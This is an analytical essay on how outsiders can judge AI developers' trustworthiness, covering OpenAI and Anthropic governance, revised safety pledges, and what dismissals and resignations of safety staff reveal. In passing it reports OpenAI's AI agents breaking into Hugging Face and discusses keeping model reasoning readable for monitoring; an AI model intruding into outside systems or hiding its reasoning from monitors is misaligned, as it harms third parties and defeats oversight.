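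Critics could answer that a company can easily give a general warning and still hide a specific problem. A developer might say that AI could one day be catastrophic, while telling customers that its latest model had passed every important test when it hadn't. The tobacco comparison is useful only if we compare what a company says about a particular matter with what its staff know about the same matter. A developer that has warned of catastrophe also can't later say that it never considered the possibility, whereas a tobacco executive could at least claim to doubt that cigarettes were harmful.

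The evidence is different too. By 1964, scientists had compared deaths among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, and informed people disagree widely about how likely one is. A developer that is optimistic about this risk may be mistaken without being dishonest. In this respect, AI today is closer to tobacco in 1954 than in 1994. Tobacco's early history isn't very reassuring, though, because the companies were already denying what their own documents acknowledged. For narrower claims about AI, such as whether a model passed a security test, the evidence is often clear enough to check.

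A bigger problem is that people study the famous scandals, including Challenger, General Motors and Wells Fargo, because they ended badly. We can learn from them how a company can fail, but not how often similar companies do.

Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 companies have a disaster, and that managers at all 10 had overruled a worried engineer. If managers did this at only 100 of the 1,000 companies, then overruling an engineer is a serious warning sign, because 10% of the companies where it happened had a disaster. If they did it at 900, the figure is about 1.1%, barely higher than the 1% for all companies. The 10 disaster reports would be identical in both cases, so someone who read only those reports couldn't tell which case was true. They would also have to study the companies where nothing went wrong, and few people write long reports about those.

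Scandals that produced lawsuits are an even more selective sample. We know what tobacco executives wrote to each other because courts forced their companies to hand over the documents. Some companies may have behaved just as badly without anyone suing them, and others may have had equally alarming memos but acted on them in time.

Philip Morris is a counterexample to the claim that a company couldn't mislead the public for decades if its scientists knew the truth and some of them were trying to make the product safer, though the case can't be used to estimate the probability that an AI developer is misleading the public. It also shows that a promise of independent research guarantees little. The companies used the committee they had announced in 1954, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for their lawsuits.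 When an AI developer funds outside safety research, it therefore matters who chooses the projects and whether the researchers can publish results that embarrass the developer.

Liggett's case is a reason to judge companies in the same industry separately. Liggett sold the same addictive product as its rivals and had joined in the same deception, but a judge who had heard nine months of evidence expected it to behave differently from them, mainly because of what it had admitted and done since.

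## Who can stop an AI company from acting unsafely, and what would it cost them?

American prosecutors ask whether a company's compliance staff have ever stopped a deal. We can ask much the same about an AI developer's governance, the rules that settle who can decide, who can object and who can remove whom. Charters and stock-market filings show who has the legal power to halt a launch or dismiss the chief executive. But a director with that power may owe her seat to the person she would have to dismiss, or may hear about a launch only afterwards. For each power, it helps to know:

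- who appoints the people who hold it;
- who can overrule them;
- what they know, and who tells them;
- what they would lose by using it;
- whether they have ever used it when the company stood to lose money.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

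Helen Toner, one of the four, gave her reasons the following year. According to Gizmodo, she said that in October 2023 two executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, showed it screenshots of what they considered lying and manipulation, and said they didn't believe he would change. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reports that she also accused him of lying to other directors while trying to push her off the board. Altman disputes her account. If she is right, the directors could dismiss him but depended on him for much of what they knew about the company.

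Altman was back within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares would have valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might have fallen through without him. Toner and two of the directors who had voted with her lost their seats. The staff and Microsoft had overruled the board, although they had no formal vote.

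Another board might still be able to remove a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors had told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, and employees might have reacted differently if they had seen the screenshots. The episode was also an imperfect test of a safety check. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, found that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because it was worried about product safety. Still, what happened to Toner could discourage other directors from a similar vote.

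### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, slightly smaller than Microsoft's, but kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to block the change. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted several terms. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes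 to its governance.

These powers are more specific than the ones the board had in 2023, and OpenAI can't quietly remove them. Their weakness was that, at the time of the restructuring, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, was also a director of the company. A director who had approved a launch for the company would then have had to judge that decision for the Foundation. The terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board.

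Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and also sits on the committee. He helped invent an important training method at OpenAI and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build the technology as fast and as easily as they can. Speaking for himself, he argues that the world should probably slow down now. A company that wanted a committee that wouldn't challenge it would have little reason to choose him, so his appointment is some evidence that the company didn't want one. But other members can outvote him, and outsiders can't see how early the committee hears about a planned launch.

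The committee isn't publicly known to have stopped a release that management wanted. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. If management chose the pause, that is evidence of management's restraint, but it doesn't show whether the committee could have imposed a pause on unwilling managers.

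### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its main check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. On 26 October 2026, the company filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides the voting power among five classes of stock:

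| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary shareholders, including the public | General matters, with one vote per share |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it |

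The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, themselves. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they act through the directors they choose, so they would need to appoint people willing to dismiss him.

The Trust also needs to fill its seats to use its majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October, before the filing. The Trust controlled four of the seven seats but had filled only three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The other three directors were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the Trust's directors had wanted to delay a launch and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have used his power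 to break ties and gone ahead.

Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, the company said when it announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and another recent appointee, Ben Bernanke, chaired the Federal Reserve. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees don't have to test models themselves, but they need to notice when a manager's summary leaves out the reasons for stopping, as Mulloy's did before the Challenger launch. That is harder for people who don't know the field.

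The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan, at least, runs a company that can't sell a drug until a regulator accepts the evidence of the drug's safety.

It is less clear who can overrule the Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and called this "a kind of failsafe" for stockholders. The required majority grows over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed to a provision that lets the company and certain groups of stockholders enforce the Trust's terms. The trust agreement was still not public in October 2026, so outsiders couldn't check the details.

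On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders and employees will together be able to overrule the Trust after the listing. If so, Anthropic has given formal votes to much the same coalition of chief executive and loyal staff that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Requiring both groups is also a safeguard, because the founders couldn't remove the Trust if employees refused. Its strength depends on whether employees would vote against the founders, and at OpenAI nearly all of them sided with the chief executive.

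The founders' 50.1% decides most votes, but not the choice of the Trust's directors. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can control the outcome. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, this power lapses only after there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days in a row, followed by another 450 days.

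The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the supervoting power was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. This could make Anthropic safer if shareholders would otherwise push for a reckless launch, but it doesn't help if the founders themselves have misjudged the risk. The Trust is supposed to cover that case, but it isn't publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a launch.

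### Google, Meta and xAI

At other developers, it is clearer who has final control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. The headline *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens Anthropic's arrangement to theirs, but none of these three companies has an outside body like the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation that chooses most of its directors.

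Meta and xAI are therefore more like Masterpiece Cakeshop, the bakery whose conduct people could predict from its owner's views. Anyone deciding whether to trust them has good reason to study Zuckerberg and Musk. If either decided to launch a model against his safety team's advice, the team would have to persuade him, resign or go to the authorities.

### What would a pause cost?

People who could stop a launch may also be among those who would lose the most from stopping it. Anthropic's revised prospectus lists about 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, and each of the other founders has nearly as many. If a delay cut the share price by $10, Amodei would lose about $2.5 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they would personally gain from a higher price, but they could still want a higher price so that they have more to give.

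An executive can face this kind of pressure without owning equity. Altman received no stake in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but he still has to raise money, keep his researchers and stay ahead of rivals. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to resist such pressure, since they would lose no shares by voting to slow the company down.

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power also give it a strong reason to keep selling. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate of about $450 billion in cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. If spread evenly, the payments would be between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate.

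But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover the same contracts for two or three years with no revenue. It could also keep selling its existing models during a pause in training. It could afford to stop for a few months, and the greater cost would probably be losing customers to a rival with a better model. In thezvi's view, this had already begun in the third quarter, when Anthropic's models fell behind and its growth slowed.

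Developers have written this rivalry into their safety frameworks. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

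Conditional promises can also fail together. Suppose two developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor drops it. If a third developer that never made the promise releases a powerful model without the safeguard, the other two can drop theirs without breaking their word, which lets the least careful company set the standard for all three.

Anthropic tells investors in its filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that a catastrophic incident could cause more damage than it could insure against. These statements have more legal weight than a blog post, since investors can sue over a misleading filing. The same legal risk makes them weak evidence of good intentions, because even a company that never planned to give up any money for safety would have reason to include them to help defend itself if investors later complained.

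### Which promises did Anthropic break?

A company breaks a promise when it acts against one that is still in force. If it withdraws the promise first, that is a revision, which can be announced or unannounced. Anthropic disclosed a small broken promise in October 2024, when it reported that it had finished one set of tests three days after its own deadline. The delay probably harmed nobody, and the disclosure gave outsiders some reason to expect that the company would report other broken promises.

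The critic whose list started the November 2025 dispute made more serious charges. Several concern the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, which sorts models by level of danger and requires stricter safeguards at higher levels. All its versions are public, so anyone can compare them.

| What Anthropic had undertaken | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| To manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause (2023) | Later versions left this out, and the list of changes didn't mention it | Unannounced revision |
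| To define the tests for the next level before training models at the current one (2023) | Anthropic removed this in October 2024 and acknowledged it only in a later version's list of changes | Unannounced revision, acknowledged late |
| To protect models at the third level against theft by insiders | Anthropic exempted many employees with access to the relevant systems in May 2025, a week before its first launch at that level | Revision just before the promise took effect |

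The cloud contracts make the first row look worse. A company that had kept planning its finances around a possible pause might still have signed them, but it would have had to explain how they fitted with that plan. The timing of the third change is also a bad sign. Anthropic may have found the original wording impractical only when it tried to apply it, as people usually do, but outsiders relying on the promise still lost part of it just when it would first have protected them.

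The charge that Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities is much harder to settle. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from conversations with Dario Amodei believing that the company had made that commitment. According to the critic, so did Nishad Singh, a former executive at FTX, which was also an early investor. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategic preference at the time, never a policy. Without a written promise, we can't call the launch a breach. We can conclude that private assurances from Anthropic's leaders are not very reliable unless someone writes them down, since two investors apparently heard a commitment that some employees say didn't exist.

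The critic also accused Anthropic of lobbying against the kind of regulation it claimed to want. In July 2023, Amodei told the Senate that the law should require testing and audits. A year later, his company opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state sue developers over inadequate safety plans before any harm occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what good practice was, and proposed holding companies liable for actual catastrophes instead. After legislators accepted most of its amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but didn't formally support it.

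In 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the misleading claim that New York's RAISE Act posed a risk to smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on training. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is more ambiguous, because a company can want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. It also endorsed a later California law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks.

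Some of the other charges, including a claim that Anthropic's leaders ignore the exact wording of their own policy, depend on anonymous sources, so readers can't check them. The complaint about secret agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company has better support, because a former employee publicly confirmed the terms of his own agreement.

The critic argued that these changes nearly always suited the business, which would be unlikely if Anthropic were simply learning more about the risks. If each of five independent revisions were equally likely to tighten or loosen a promise, all five would loosen it only about 3% of the time. But a critic looking for loosened promises will find them, so a proper calculation would have to count every revision, including those that made the policy stricter, and weigh each by its importance. The revisions also aren't independent,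 since several could follow from one decision that the first policy was too rigid.

### The pause pledge

In February 2026, three months after the critic's post, Anthropic published a new version of its policy that dropped its best-known promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

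Anthropic announced this revision, and its reason, that a pause by one company might mainly help its rivals, isn't absurd. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it didn't depend on them. Outsiders had hoped it would bind the company even with a competitor close behind. Anthropic was honest to withdraw a promise it no longer meant to keep. Anyone relying on its remaining promises now has reason to ask which of them it would also withdraw if a rival caught up.

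### Trusting a record, a person or nobody

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had already warned against relying on such a pledge. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that anyone who trusts an AI company because of one governance mechanism or one "ironclad commitment" will be disappointed. He argued that the facts change too quickly and that companies are unwise to make such promises. He suggested looking at everything a company has done, comparing it with competitors and judging it as a whole. He said people who can't do that should trust no AI company, which he thinks is a perfectly good position.

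Karnofsky has a large financial interest in the answer. He is married to Daniela Amodei, and the interviewer put the family's stake in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. He called this a legitimate concern and told listeners not to trust him. He spoke before the critic's list appeared, so he wasn't answering its charges.

He is right that a single pledge is weak evidence, like a dealer's single reassurance. But judging the whole record has a weakness too, because an overall impression gives two people who disagree about a company nothing to check, and each can explain away the inconvenient parts. With a specific promise, they can check whether the company did what it said. Karnofsky says he could give a job applicant a list of 20 responsible things Anthropic has done. The critic could probably produce an opposing list just as long, and we couldn't predict from either list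 how the company will behave when keeping a promise requires a bigger sacrifice than any it has made so far to keep one.

Karnofsky is also comfortable trusting Anthropic partly because he knows its founders extremely well. Few outsiders do, and Toner argued in The Verge in November 2026 that safety can't rest on trusting one person. She also has a personal interest, since she lost her board seat after voting to dismiss Altman, but her experience is evidence against relying on formal powers alone. Her board didn't trust Altman and had the authority to remove him, yet he was back within a week of his dismissal.

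Karnofsky has less faith in unusual corporate structures than he used to, calls Anthropic's Trust an experiment, and sees no way to bring the risk down to a low level without government policy. These views give a reason to prefer checks that officials outside the company can enforce. OpenAI's safety committee has some outside protection of this kind, because two attorneys general negotiated its powers. Anthropic chose the terms of its own Trust and hasn't published the agreement.

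## What do employees' sincerity, dissent and departures tell an outsider?

Outsiders can't see most of a developer's decisions, but they can read what its employees write, and many of them write about the dangers of AI with obvious sincerity. Their sincerity is evidence that the company is trustworthy only if an untrustworthy company would find it harder to recruit and keep such people.

Well-meaning employees are arguably a reason for outsiders to trust a company on safety. A participant in the 2025 dispute pointed out that the many Anthropic employees who left OpenAI in protest would make a conspiracy hard to sustain. They can easily find other work, and they can object before the company makes a decision, while outsiders usually hear about it afterwards. But conscientious people sometimes have good reasons to join a company they don't trust.

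### Why a worried person takes the job

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder where he had studied AI risk for about seven years, to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He published a long explanation of his decision. He thinks that the chance of AI destroying humanity's future is in double digits, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan. He wrote that nobody in a wiser world would let companies take this risk with what they currently know.

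He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the most useful job he could do. He also thinks the company probably does more good than harm, but said his decision didn't depend on that. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there.

If many safety researchers reason this way, their presence is weak evidence about their employer, because a careless developer may need them more than a careful one. It is still some evidence, since Carlsmith said he would be less comfortable at some of Anthropic's competitors. Suppose a trustworthy developer would attract someone like him 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 40% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise even odds that the developer is trustworthy to three to two.

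Carlsmith wrote about his move partly to keep people from taking it as a stronger endorsement than he intended. Most employees never publish their reservations, so a company can benefit from their reputations without outsiders hearing their doubts.

Carlsmith's writing about Anthropic is more informative than his decision to join it. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, though it would have to approve what he published about his work there. A company that wanted to hide the risks would have had good reason to refuse. But he is also wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would be very expensive, and wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if it should. Although he likes the company and knows the subject well, he can't vouch for the promises that outsiders most need it to keep.

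One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, but that those views didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. Outsiders see too little of the lobbying to be sure. If the reader is right, asking more employees what they believe won't help outsiders much to predict what Anthropic tells legislators.

### Shares, friends and status

Another reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares in Anthropic when he might one day have to say something that lowered their value. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, freedom and family. He said he might give them up later.

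An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company said they couldn't remember thinking about the shares' value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Someone answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought other sources of bias were stronger, such as having friends at work, holding a stable and prestigious job, and being in the know.

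Like Anthropic's founders, employees who plan to give their shares away can still want a high price. According to one of them, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their shares. If such an employee has $10 million in shares and donates half, charities get $20 million. If the share price halves first, and the match is in shares, charities get $10 million. A generous employee could feel worse about charities losing that $10 million than a selfish one would about losing the same amount personally.

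Owning shares can also make an employee's objection more persuasive. Colleagues may listen more carefully to an employee who argues for a delay that would cost everyone money, including that employee. Outsiders also learn more when an employee with shares criticises the company than when the same employee defends it.

### Who can speak, and to whom?

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it. If they refused, they could lose equity they had already earned. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the equity provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not take their equity or enforce the ban on criticism.

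Before the Vox report, an outsider might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no complaints. Some may have had none, but others risked losing much of their wealth by speaking, and the agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Anthropic had also used secret terms with some departing employees, but its October 2024 safety policy promised not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns the same month.

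California's SB 53 has protected some employees who report safety concerns at frontier developers since January 2026. It covers those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and regularly tell their directors about the reports.

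These protections leave large gaps. They don't cover an engineer who trains models and comes across a problem outside his or her job, or someone who takes a concern to a journalist or an outside researcher. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels fail. SB 53 doesn't require this. Older whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but a developer can do many alarming things legally.

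### Warnings that reached the board

The engineers' objections to the Challenger launch never reached the people at NASA who could have stopped it. Security warnings at OpenAI reportedly did reach the company's leadership, and the dispute is about what happened next.

In early 2023, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), executives believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer information had been stolen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on preventing harm from future AI, then wrote to the board that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024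 for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising his concerns and disputed his description of its security.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. They complained, for instance, that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. According to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories.

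In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees said they weren't surprised. But planting a microphone is a different problem from letting too many people read code, and a court has yet to decide whether he did it. OpenAI managers' reported reaction is better evidence about the warnings. One source told NDTV that in August an executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If so, OpenAI had people it could assign to the problem. The reassignment came the month after its AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell whether managers were finally acting on years of warnings or reacting to a public embarrassment.

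### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked to keep models' reasoning readable. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers can read these steps for signs of bad intentions. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally, which might make them more capable but harder to monitor.

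Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that during the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and that Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says he also showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it. The article also reports that METR, the nonprofit investigating the Hugging Face attack, had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and that Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR at the time.

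On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused", and the company began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They say they have never leaked confidential information, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

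They published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a different account of each person's dismissal. The table combines these accounts with what the researchers and OpenAI have said elsewhere.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What OpenAI has said about it |
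|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing the rules | It had not approved Signal, but that was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety groups | He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details | The same |
| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident | The access itself was not a problem |

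According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that he believed the real reason for his firing was his warnings about monitoring. The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups.

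OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. It said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also said that it was completing contracts with outside assessors and that it agreed about the need to preserve monitoring.

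A company would deny dismissing people for dissent whether or not it had done so, and we would expect the researchers to deny leaking whether or not they had, so these denials are very weak evidence. Seeing the policy and its date would be more informative, because OpenAI says the policy was clear, while the researchers say the rules for the METR investigation didn't exist yet. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping personnel matters private, but it could show the policy and its evidence to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter.

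Even that might not settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Suppose 50 employees had used Signal to discuss work with outsiders and the company had dismissed only the three most outspoken. Those three would have broken a rule, and the company would also have punished dissent. To find out, someone would have to know how OpenAI treated everyone else who did the same thing.

Aschenbrenner's case looks similar, since he too had warned the board before OpenAI dismissed him for leaking. But people who work with outside safety groups have more chances to mishandle information, so we would expect some dismissals like these even at a company that tolerated dissent. Two disputed cases can't establish that OpenAI retaliates, but they give its remaining safety staff a reason to keep quiet until they know which conversations are allowed. An outsider should therefore read less into their silence.

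### Leaving without blaming colleagues

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the same weeks. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its safety framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most capable models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

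Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He blamed a culture that rushes from one launch to the next. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said this worked well for chatbots, but that systems able to act in the world need far more rigour. He compared them to a commercial flight, where if a tired mechanic ticks the wrong box, other checks should catch the mistake before it causes a disaster.

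An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done both that summer and autumn. But Robinson's complaint was that OpenAI fixes problems after they appear, and pausing after every incident would fit that description. To rebut him, OpenAI would need to show that it had added safeguards before anything went wrong, or had delayed a launch because a backup was missing.

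Robinson's testimony is unusually useful because he oversaw the reports that outsiders rely on and had little to gain by praising the colleagues he had left. But it is still one person's judgement about how much care is enough, and he may have seen the safety team's frustrations more clearly than the work of other departments. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made a similar accusation about OpenAI's "internal culture" when he sued the company in November, though no court has tested it (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

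Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change, but found this almost impossible because the company was moving so fast. If he is right, employees can be free to object but not have enough time to persuade anyone.

### Sincere people in a race

Jacob Coxon spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and resigned that September. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could responsibly build AI with broadly superhuman abilities without government intervention or a coordinated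 slowdown.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes Coxon as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't really absorbed the danger. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reports that, according to his posts, people at Anthropic had absorbed it, but they expected nobody else to act responsibly and concluded that they had to get there first. If Coxon is right, the two companies' employees differ considerably in how well they understand the risk, but the companies are doing much the same thing.

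Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger knows more than Coxon about Anthropic's safety research and had more to lose by agreeing with him, so on this point his reply is stronger evidence than the resignation. It also counts in Anthropic's favor that a senior employee evidently felt able to say this, and a customer might reasonably become more confident that its staff will admit problems, though less confident that they have solved them.

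### Resignations, silence and petitions

Large companies have so many employees that somebody will nearly always resign in protest. Suppose a careful developer has 3,000 staff and each has a one in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year. The chance of at least one such resignation is about 95% (1 − 0.999^3000). If the chance per employee is four in 1,000 at a careless developer of the same size, the chance of at least one is over 99.9%. Seeing at least one resignation is therefore only about 1.05 times as likely at the careless company, so it barely changes the odds that a developer is careless.

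We can learn more from the number of resignations. On these invented figures, we would expect three a year at the careful company and twelve at the careless one, so twelve would be a serious warning. But people don't decide independently, since one resignation can encourage others and a frightening incident can push several people out at once. We would also need to know how many people worked there and what jobs they did. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI, in addition to the two leaders of its team for controlling future superhuman AI. Ten departures would be unremarkable across a company of thousands, but these came from a small group.

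People who resign publicly are also self-selected. They tend to be more worried than their colleagues, more willing to give up money, or better at writing. An outsider should therefore pay more attention to what they report than to how alarmed they are. In 2024, Jan Leike, who had co-led that OpenAI team, said it had been struggling to get computing power, although the company had promised it 20%. Someone with access could check that claim more easily than a general claim that safety had become a lower priority.

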